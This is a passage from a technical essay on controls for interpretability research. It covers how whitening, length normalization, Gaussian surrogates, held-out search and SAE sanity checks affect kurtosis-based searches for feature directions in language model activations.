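*Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy* (Ahnouch and Elaachak, 2026) found an example of the first kind in CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The paper examined CLIP's 768-number output vectors for 5,000 images. The 95 directions of greatest variance held 66% of the total variance before whitening and 12% afterwards. Most of the non-Gaussianity was in the low-variance directions, which whitening amplifies. Excess kurtosis averaged 0.54 along the principal axes, which are the uncorrelated directions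 that whitening rescales, and 0.02 along the network's own coordinates.

Language models with massive activations may be closer to the second kind. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that a single coordinate holds 59% of the variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama 3.1 8B. If Qwen's coordinate had an excess kurtosis of 1,000 and all the others were independent Gaussians, a direction that weights every coordinate equally would have an excess kurtosis of about 350 before whitening and almost zero after.

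Researchers therefore need to draw their random baselines in the same coordinates as the directions they test. Liu and Han drew theirs in normalized but unwhitened coordinates, whereas ICA chooses directions that are at right angles in whitened coordinates. The mismatch probably made little difference, because if 768 independent components have an average excess kurtosis of 100, a random direction in the whitened space averages only about 0.4. That estimate assumes the components are truly independent, which they aren't, but redrawing the random directions after whitening would take little compute.

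Whitening can also change what a search finds. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B with and without whitening. For SAEs that penalize the sum of the coefficients, whitening raised the accuracy of detecting a concept from a single feature from 75.7% to 81.2%. The share of variance explained fell from 81% to 77%, perhaps because whitening gives noisy directions as much weight as any other. These scores measure how useful SAE features are, not kurtosis, but they show that the choice of coordinates matters even when the same directions are available.

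### Which tokens set the scale

The whitening matrix also depends on how tokens are weighted. Yokoi compared weighting words equally with weighting them by frequency on STS-B, a test of sentence similarity. For GloVe word vectors, whitening with equal weights raised the score from 46.2 to 52.2, and whitening with frequency weights raised it to 66.9. For word2vec vectors, equal weights lowered the score from 57.0 to 56.0, while frequency weights raised it to 66.5.

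When each token occurrence contributes one activation, ordinary whitening already weights words by their real frequencies. When it is applied to an embedding table with one row per vocabulary entry, it weights all entries equally. For a word with 5% frequency and an offset of 10, the variance along its direction is 5.75 across token occurrences but about 1 across GPT-2's vocabulary entries, so only whitening over token occurrences shrinks that direction noticeably.

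Measured across token occurrences, this direction has an excess kurtosis of 10.3 whichever matrix we use, since both are invertible. But ICA assumes that its input has variance one in every direction, which is false if we compute the whitening from vocabulary entries and run ICA on token occurrences.

### Where the proof stops protecting the result

Dropping low-variance components breaks the proof because the map is no longer invertible. In the two-coordinate example, the non-Gaussian coordinate holds just under 1% of the variance. A rule that keeps 99% of the variance would discard it, and the highest excess kurtosis would fall from 15 to 0. Liu and Han halve the number of ICA components when a layer does not converge, and standard ICA software makes that reduction by keeping the directions of greatest variance. A direction missing from such a layer's results may therefore have been discarded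 before the search began.

Regularization has a milder effect. Sarawatula and Klindt divide each principal axis by $\sqrt{\lambda+\varepsilon}$, where $\lambda$ is the axis's variance and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by near-zero numbers. This map is still invertible, so it preserves every kurtosis value. However, an axis whose variance equals $\varepsilon$ ends up with variance 1/2 instead of 1. The data is then not fully white, so ICA can miss the best directions because it only considers directions at right angles to each other.

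With too few samples, the kurtosis values remain after whitening but aren't evidence about the distribution the samples came from. Any 769 points in 768 dimensions form a regular simplex after whitening, unless they lie in a smaller subspace. Projecting them onto the direction towards any one point then gives an excess kurtosis of 764, even if the points are Gaussian noise. Whitening doesn't create this value, because a direction that separates that point from all the others already existed.

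### Gaussian surrogates

The natural null for whitened data is a Gaussian surrogate, a set of artificial activations drawn from a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the real ones. It keeps the variance in each direction and the correlations between coordinates, but no other structure.

Every projection of the surrogate is Gaussian. With a million samples, its excess kurtosis along a fixed direction is zero, give or take about 0.005, so almost any direction in the real activations will exceed it. The surrogate is more useful for calibrating a search, because running ICA on it would show how much non-Gaussianity the search finds by chance. This matters most for small samples. With 10,000 samples in 768 dimensions, a direction that points at one sample has an excess kurtosis of about 59.

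The surrogate should go through exactly the same steps as the real data, because whitening can itself produce an apparent match with Gaussian theory. Ahnouch and Elaachak describe a case in which earlier researchers reported such a match for the lengths of whitened CLIP vectors. Whitening a sample with its own covariance forces the average squared length to equal the number of dimensions, whatever the distribution, and the reported match in the spread of the lengths followed from this identity. The spread was actually 5.6 times too large for images and 8.1 times too large for captions, compared with the correct Gaussian value.

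Scoring higher than a Gaussian surrogate shows that the activations are non-Gaussian, but not that the network learned anything. Both the "after" direction (8.2) and a random embedding table (188) score higher than the surrogate.

Ahnouch and Elaachak built a second surrogate with the same mean, covariance and distribution of whitened lengths as the real image data, but with each whitened vector pointing in a random direction. Along the principal axes, its excess kurtosis was 0.25, compared with 0.54 for the real data and zero for the Gaussian surrogate. Differences in length alone could produce nearly half of the excess there. They cannot be the full explanation, because the second surrogate's excess kurtosis was also 0.25 along the network's own coordinates, where the real data's was only 0.02.

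In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) used a cruder null, a standard Gaussian. They found that the token embeddings of GPT-2 and other models were much easier to rebuild from a few directions than samples from this Gaussian. Unlike the embeddings, a standard Gaussian varies equally in all directions, so some of the gap may come from the embeddings' covariance, which a matched surrogate would have reproduced.

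### Surrogates in GPT-2

Researchers have used matched surrogates on GPT-2 Small to study how the network responds to them, not to measure kurtosis. *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (Heimersheim and Mendel, 2024) found that small shifts to a real activation barely changed the model's predictions, while the same shifts to a surrogate had more effect. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) matched its surrogates to 32,000 real activations and found a similar difference. This is good evidence that GPT-2 responds to structure beyond the mean and covariance. Both studies used the trained model, so they don't show whether an untrained one would respond the same way.

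A second finding was less robust. Moving one real activation towards another changed later activations sooner than moving it towards a surrogate. In Giglemiani and colleagues' version, the sharpest change came after 41 steps on average for real targets and 52 for surrogates. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, noticed that both kinds of movement also subtract the original activation, which itself has a large effect, so they instead moved along the difference between two unrelated activations. Real and surrogate differences then had almost the same effect on the predictions, and the surrogate ones had more effect than directions drawn uniformly at random. SAE directions also had more effect than the uniform ones, but some had less than the surrogate differences, so the uniform baseline had exaggerated how unusual the SAE directions were.

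Random directions drawn from the activations' covariance can be nearly identical when one coordinate dominates. Reblitz-Richardson drew directions this way to test how much of a direction lies in a small subspace related to moral content. In Qwen2.5-7B, nearly all the random directions aligned with the dominant coordinate, and the cutoff for the top 5% rose to 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.26 in OLMo 3, which has no dominant coordinate. In a kurtosis study, thousands of such directions would provide little more information than a single one.

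Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the effective number of dimensions in Qwen from 1.0 to 39. But in one test, this led to the opposite conclusion from removing the dominant coordinates. Drawing uniform directions after full whitening avoids the dominant coordinate if there are enough samples to estimate the covariance.

### Length normalization

Length normalization divides each token occurrence's activation by its own length, so it is not a linear map and the invariance proof does not apply. For a pure scale mixture, the division cancels the varying scale exactly.

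The table assumes 768 dimensions with independent Gaussian noise of variance one in each.

| Source of the non-Gaussianity | Excess kurtosis before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of vectors five times as long, typical direction | 11 | 0 |
| "after", offset 10 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| "after" in a random embedding table | 188 | 188 |
| Massive activation at the first of 1,024 tokens | 1,019 | 187 |

The "after" direction loses a little kurtosis because its offset makes the vectors containing it about 6% longer, so normalization shrinks them slightly more. The massive activation loses most of its kurtosis because, after normalization, no vector can extend more than √768, or 27.7, noise standard deviations in any direction. Both remain far from Gaussian, so length normalization leaves fixed offsets of particular tokens and positions largely in place.

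Length normalization can also fail to remove differences in spread that affect only some directions. Suppose a few high-variance directions always contribute 100 to an activation's squared length, while the remaining directions contribute 1 for half the tokens and 9 for the other half. The total length hardly varies, so dividing by it lowers the typical excess kurtosis in the remaining directions only from 1.92 to 1.85.

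Ahnouch and Elaachak found this pattern in image encoders. They split the low-variance directions into two halves, and the sizes of the two parts had a correlation of 0.88 across images, whether or not they normalized length first. Normalizing after whitening should remove more of this variation, because the low-variance directions make up most of a whitened vector's length.

Length normalization can create non-Gaussianity. If 10% of tokens have a large component in one direction that doubles their length, normalization halves their projections onto all the others. A direction that was Gaussian before normalization then has an excess kurtosis of about 0.18.

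Liu and Han normalize lengths mainly to help ICA converge. With a million activations per layer, and every component required to stabilize, ICA succeeded on 2 of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers without normalization and 8 with it. When only 95% of the components had to stabilize, it succeeded on 6 layers without normalization and 10 with it. The benefit varied with sample size, and at 100,000 activations per layer, ICA met the stricter requirement on 7 layers with or without normalization. These counts show that normalization can make ICA converge more reliably, but they don't measure how much kurtosis it removes. Liu and Han's kurtosis comparison doesn't measure this either, because it uses only normalized activations.

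Normalization also discards any information carried by vector length. Yokoi shows that in some word-vector models, words that are more informative about their context have longer vectors. In Ahnouch and Elaachak's encoders, typical images tended to have longer raw vectors than unusual ones. If length carries similar information in a language model, normalization could remove something the model has learned. Repeating the analysis on unnormalized activations would show which directions depend on length, although ICA may fail to converge on many layers.

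## What can still mislead when a direction survives the controls?

A direction can survive every control described so far and still mislead us in two ways that changing the input text doesn't fix. It may be non-Gaussian only in the sample we searched, or it may be a real product of training that the network never uses.

### How a search finds structure in noise

Suppose the activations are pure Gaussian noise with $d$ = 768 independent coordinates of variance one. Every direction then has a true excess kurtosis of zero. But each sample, like a vector in a random embedding table, projects to about √768, or 27.7, onto its own direction, while the other samples project to ordinary Gaussian values. This is a rare offset with a frequency of $p = 1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. For large $n$, the formula for rare offsets becomes

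$$\kappa \approx \frac{d^2/n}{(1+d/n)^2}.$$

With 10,000 samples this is 59/1.16, or about 51. Whitening the sample first gives the 59 mentioned earlier, because every direction then has variance 1 and the denominator becomes 1.

| Samples | 768 dimensions (GPT-2 Small) | 2,304 dimensions (Gemma 2 2B) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 51 | 350 |
| 100,000 | 5.8 | 51 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.6 | 5.3 |

Even in noise, a search that maximizes kurtosis will find values at least as high as those in the table. These values depend on the square of the dimension, so a network with three times as many dimensions needs nine times as many samples to keep them the same. Liu and Han's component for "get" in Gemma 2 2B has an excess kurtosis of 4.4, below the table's 5.3. Their search is less sensitive to single extreme samples and their annotators could label the component, so it is probably real, but its kurtosis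 alone would not show that.

A search that returns 768 directions should find the "after" direction, which has a kurtosis of 8.2, in a sample of a million tokens, but could easily miss it in a sample of 10,000. In the smaller sample the word appears about ten times, and thousands of directions that each point at one random activation have a higher kurtosis.

### What mathematicians have proved

Bickel, Kur and Nadler studied this problem in 2018 for pure Gaussian data. According to the summary in *Wasserstein Projection Pursuit of Non-Gaussian Signals* (Mukherjee, Mukherjee and Ghoshdastidar, 2023), every projection looks Gaussian if the number of samples grows much faster than the number of dimensions. If the number of dimensions grows much faster, then for any distribution with mean zero, a search can find a projection that resembles it. *Projection Pursuit with Applications to scRNA Sequencing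 Data* (2019) gives the mean-zero condition.

The reassuring half of this theorem doesn't extend to kurtosis, because the theorem measures the gap between two distributions by the largest difference in the share of data below any value. One extreme sample in 10,000 changes that share by only 0.0001 but can raise the excess kurtosis to 51. For kurtosis, the number of samples has to be large compared with $d^2$, not just $d$.

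Huang, Sellke and Sun (2026), in *Algorithmic Threshold for High-Dimensional Projection Pursuit I*, consider the intermediate case where samples and dimensions grow in proportion. Earlier work had shown that pure noise has non-Gaussian projections in this case, but that they can't be arbitrarily far from Gaussian. Huang and colleagues worked out exactly which of these projections a broad class of efficient algorithms, including many gradient-based methods, can find. A projection outside this set would suggest real structure. Their result describes whole distributions, and they measure the distance between two distributions by the root-mean-square amount that values must move to turn one into the other. A single extreme sample again changes this distance little (by at most about 0.28 in the example with 10,000 samples), so the result doesn't give a usable limit on kurtosis.

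Grozavescu and Girolami (2026), in *Search Dimension in Unlabeled Projection Pursuit*, prove that if the number of samples $n$ is even and the noise has at least $n-1$ dimensions, some direction has a sample excess kurtosis of exactly −2. This is the lowest possible value, and the same value as a feature that is on for half of all tokens. A related result by Pires and Branco, cited in *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021), explains why. With that many dimensions, any two-dimensional arrangement of the points can be matched by some projection, up to stretching, rotating and shifting.

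No language model comes close to meeting this condition when a study uses a million tokens. Milder false minima appear before that point, but a single sample can't create a deep minimum the way it can create a high maximum.

Grozavescu and Girolami also bound both overestimates and underestimates, which limits false maxima. The sample kurtosis differs from the true value by at most a constant times $\sqrt{L/n} + L^2/n$ in all directions simultaneously, where $L$ is roughly $d\log(3n)$. The second term matches the $d^2/n$ of the single-sample direction except for the logarithm. But the theorem requires $n$ to exceed a multiple of $L^2$, which would take about 250 million samples in 768 dimensions even if that multiple were 1. Running the search on noise is therefore more informative than the theorem for a realistic study.

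Mukherjee and colleagues show for another measure, the root-mean-square distance that Huang and colleagues also use, that directions that look far from Gaussian in the sample are also far from Gaussian in the underlying distribution if $d/n$ is small enough and the data has no heavy tails. Massive activations violate the assumption about tails, and all these results assume independent samples, which tokens are not.

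### Repeating the whole search

The practical answer is to give each control the same opportunity to find extreme directions as the trained network had.

1. Divide the documents at random into a search half and a scoring half, and use this division for every network and every control.
2. On the search half, run the complete analysis separately for the trained network and each control. Use the same number of tokens, preprocessing, number of components, stopping rule and number of restarts.
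3. Fix the directions, together with the whitening that goes with them, and compute their excess kurtosis on the scoring half.
4. Compare like with like: the trained network's best direction with the control's best, and its hundredth with the control's hundredth.
5. Draw whole documents from the scoring half, with replacement, until there are as many as before. Recompute the kurtosis, and repeat this a few hundred times to see how much it varies.

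Equal sample sizes matter because the search effect depends strongly on sample size. If we gave the trained GPT-2 Small a million tokens and the untrained one 100,000, directions that point at single samples could produce 0.6 in the trained network and 5.8 in the untrained one, making the control look more structured than it is. The number of components matters too, because halving it for one network when ICA fails to converge changes the space that the search can explore.

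If we skip the second search and project the control's activations onto the directions from the trained network, we learn whether those directions depend on what the control removed. This is useful when the network stays the same and only the text changes. For example, it can show that a phrase detector stops responding when we shuffle the words, but it doesn't show how non-Gaussian the best directions in the shuffled data would be. With a Gaussian surrogate, the projection can't correct for searching, because every fixed direction scores about zero. In an untrained network, the trained network's directions have no particular meaning.

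Scoring on new data removes most of the search effect. In pure noise, a direction that scores 51 on the sample it points at scores about zero on new samples. Choosing the best of 768 scores on the new data raises the score through selection, but only by about 0.02 with half a million independent tokens.

### Why whole documents?

Tokens that share a topic are not independent, so a million tokens provide less evidence than a million independent samples. Attention increases this dependence by mixing information from earlier tokens into later ones.

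Even a small component shared by the tokens in a document can raise excess kurtosis. Suppose we have 1,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, all Gaussian noise in 768 dimensions, but a tenth of the variance comes from a random vector shared by every token in a document. Each shared vector has a length of about 8.8 and affects 0.1% of the data. The direction of one document's shared vector then has an excess kurtosis of about 5, compared with 0.6 if all the tokens were independent.

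Holding out whole documents would expose this direction, but holding out random tokens would not, because the scoring half would still contain tokens from the same document.

Resampling tokens also gives false confidence about topics. Suppose a topic has an offset of 10 and covers 0.1% of the text, all of it in one document out of 1,000. Its excess kurtosis is 8.2. If we resample individual tokens, the kurtosis changes by only about 0.2. If we resample documents, the document containing the topic is absent from about 37% of the new samples, where the kurtosis falls to zero, and appears twice in about 18%, where it rises to 13.7. The "after" direction easily passes the document resampling check because the word's thousand occurrences are spread over many documents.

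Splitting the documents into a search half and a scoring half can miss learned features that appear in very few documents. If a feature occurs in only one document, one of the halves lacks it, so it can never pass. If it occurs in five, all five land in the same half about 6% of the time. Liu and Han's component for a memorized string of code could fail this way if few of their documents contain the string. Resampling also can't reveal extremes that are too rare to appear in the data, so the range it gives for kurtosis is often too narrow.

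Held-out data can show that a search failed, but it can't supply the direction the search missed. Grozavescu and Girolami tested this by searching for the direction of lowest kurtosis in data made of two balanced clusters, to which they added coordinates of pure noise. On new data, the directions from the unrestricted search scored near zero, and they became almost perpendicular to the true direction as the number of noise coordinates grew. With 800 validation samples, a false direction could score better than the true one by chance. With 12,800, the true direction ranked first when the researchers supplied it, but the search had never found it. Doubling the data barely improved the unrestricted search.

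This experiment concerns minimum kurtosis, but the same problem could affect the "after" direction in a sample of 10,000 tokens. Held-out scoring would discard the thousands of false directions that outrank it, but "after" might still not be among those left. A low held-out score is therefore evidence against the directions that the search returned, but not against the network having a learned feature.

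### A control on the fitting method

Comparing against an untrained network tests whether the structure depends on what the network learned. We can also keep the trained network and remove part of what the fitting method learns.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. They compared ordinary SAEs with three restricted versions:

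- a frozen decoder, whose directions are random and never change;
- a frozen encoder, whose random weights determine what each feature responds to, although training still adjusts its threshold;
- a soft-frozen decoder, whose directions start random and may move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting point.

The soft-frozen version came close to an ordinary SAE on every measure. With about 160 features active at a time, it explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the ordinary one. In another SAE design, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 for interpretability and the ordinary one scored 0.90. The soft-frozen version did as well or better at editing one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without disturbing other facts.

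The fully frozen versions did worse but still surprisingly well, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance. When a single feature was used to detect a concept such as a profession or a sentiment, accuracy was 70% with the frozen decoder and 65% with the frozen encoder, compared with 70% for the ordinary SAE and 50% for guessing. With tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

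The soft-frozen result is weaker evidence against SAEs than it first appears, because training can still change a soft-frozen direction a great deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to a random vector can also have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that vector, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The encoder also trains freely. The fully frozen versions are therefore a better test of how much of a score comes from learning in the SAE.

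Korznikov and colleagues did not measure kurtosis, which might separate these dictionaries better than their scores did. If the noise is equal in all directions, rotating the "after" direction until its cosine with the original is 0.6 reduces the offset from 10 to 6 and the excess kurtosis from 8.2 to 1.2. A fully random decoder direction would usually have excess kurtosis near zero, like the random directions in Liu and Han's comparison. This applies only to the decoder, because the encoder paired with a frozen decoder can still learn to respond to "after".

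Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the right directions. The researchers call their results a criticism of how SAEs are evaluated, not of SAEs themselves. The frozen versions also can't show what the language model learned, because they all process activations from a trained model.

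### Does the network use the direction?

*Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a January 2025 essay from the research group Apollo Research, raises a different problem. It distinguishes features of the activations, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from features of the model, which the network's own computations use. It argues that methods that examine one layer's activations in isolation will tend to find features of the activations.

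One of its examples is a network with two inputs, x and y, that always lie on a complicated curve. The network treats the inputs as unrelated and never uses the curve. Anyone who studies its activations will still find the curve and may think the network uses it. Similarly, text contains far more regularities than any language model can use, and many of them remain in the model's activations. This happens especially easily in the residual stream, where a word's vector can persist for many layers even if nothing uses it.

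In another example, a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and later layers use color and shape separately. An SAE will favor four features, one per combination, because only one then has to be active at a time. ICA may do better. If the four objects are equally common and the network adds a color vector to a shape vector, the excess kurtosis is −2 along color or shape and −1 along an equal mixture of the two. A method that looks for the largest excess kurtosis, positive or negative, would therefore find color and shape, while one that looks only for high positive kurtosis would miss them.

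Even then, ICA would only have found structure that is present, and the network may not use it. A reply to a similar point in the essay's comments raises this possibility.

Training can create directions that the rest of the network doesn't use. In the essay's fourth example, ten units in an MLP together approximate x², and the next layer uses only one combination of them. The other nine directions are by-products. They may respond to recognizable inputs and look meaningful. They would count as learned features in a comparison with an untrained network because training created them, but removing them from the activations would change nothing downstream.

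Several commenters thought the title was too strong. One argued that a layer's activations contain all the information needed for the network's prediction, so they are a good place to start. Another argued that concepts can be useful to people even if the network divides them up differently. An author replied that the same defense would apply to the network's raw coordinates, which represent the activations perfectly but nobody finds easy to read. The authors also conceded that they had no conclusive argument, which is why the title includes "may be".

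We can test a direction by intervening on it. If changing the activation along that direction changes the output as expected, the network probably uses something there. The paper accepts this as partial evidence but argues that such a test can't easily distinguish a true feature from a direction that merely lies close to one. It favors using information from other layers, gradients or weights to choose the directions instead.

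I think the replies are right that intervention makes the problem manageable. But the essay is still right in its central point that no measurement of kurtosis, under any control, can show that the network uses a direction.

### Removing single-token features

Subtracting token averages, a strict control, would entirely discard a feature that detects only a single token, but *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* reports that intervening to remove such features usually has a measurable effect.

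Wherever a feature was active, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the residual stream and ran the rest of the network. They then measured the change in the logit of the feature's own token, the score that the network converts into a probability for the next token. For comparison, they removed other features of similar strength. They tested every available layer in seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of the 208 layers, removing single-token features lowered the logit significantly more than removing the comparison features.

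The effects are often small. In six of the seven combinations, the median change in the logit was between −0.002 and −0.03. For function words, the category that would include "after", the average change was −0.22, which lowers the odds of that token by about a fifth. Only 38% of the features for function words changed the logit by more than 0.1.

Part of this also has a simpler explanation. GPT-2 uses the same table of vectors to embed input tokens and to score predictions, so subtracting a vector that resembles the embedding of "after" directly lowers the score for "after", even if no later layer uses that vector. One check compared the single-token features with others chosen to be about as close to the token's embedding. The single-token features still had a significantly larger effect in eight of nine tests, but good matches were scarce, and the typical gap in cosine was 0.18 for the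 Gemma SAEs and 0.51 for the Llama ones. Closeness to the embedding does account for some of the effect, since in the first layer tested in Llama 3.1 8B, the comparison features lowered the logit by 1.3 on average, compared with 1.9 for the single-token features.

The choice of measure is another weakness. At the word "after", the study measures how strongly the network predicts that "after" will come next *again*. A more relevant test would check whether removing the direction makes the network worse at predicting the word that actually follows. It would also repeat the removal in an untrained network, where a shared table could make the logit drop without any learning.

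The effect also depends on the SAE. For the token "al" (as in "et al.") at layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, removing one SAE's feature lowered the logit by 0.38, while removing its counterpart in another SAE lowered it by 2.72. Both SAEs describe the same network, so we can't treat either figure as the importance of "al". A small effect can also mean that other features compensate. In the two Llama-based models, the token stayed within twice its original rank after 96% to 98% of removals.

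The study reports a kurtosis of 2.65 for single-token features and −0.08 for others, but it computes these values from each feature's most strongly activating tokens, so they aren't comparable with kurtosis over all token occurrences. The values also follow partly from the definition of a single-token feature, which requires one token to stand out from the rest.

Another way to intervene is to push an activation along a direction and measure how far it has to move before later layers respond. *Finding features in transformers* did this with the average activation for Mandarin text minus the average for English. Later layers responded to much smaller pushes along these directions than along SAE directions, which behaved much like random ones. Running the same test on high-kurtosis ICA directions, with random directions of matching covariance as the baseline, would show whether later layers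 are unusually sensitive to them.
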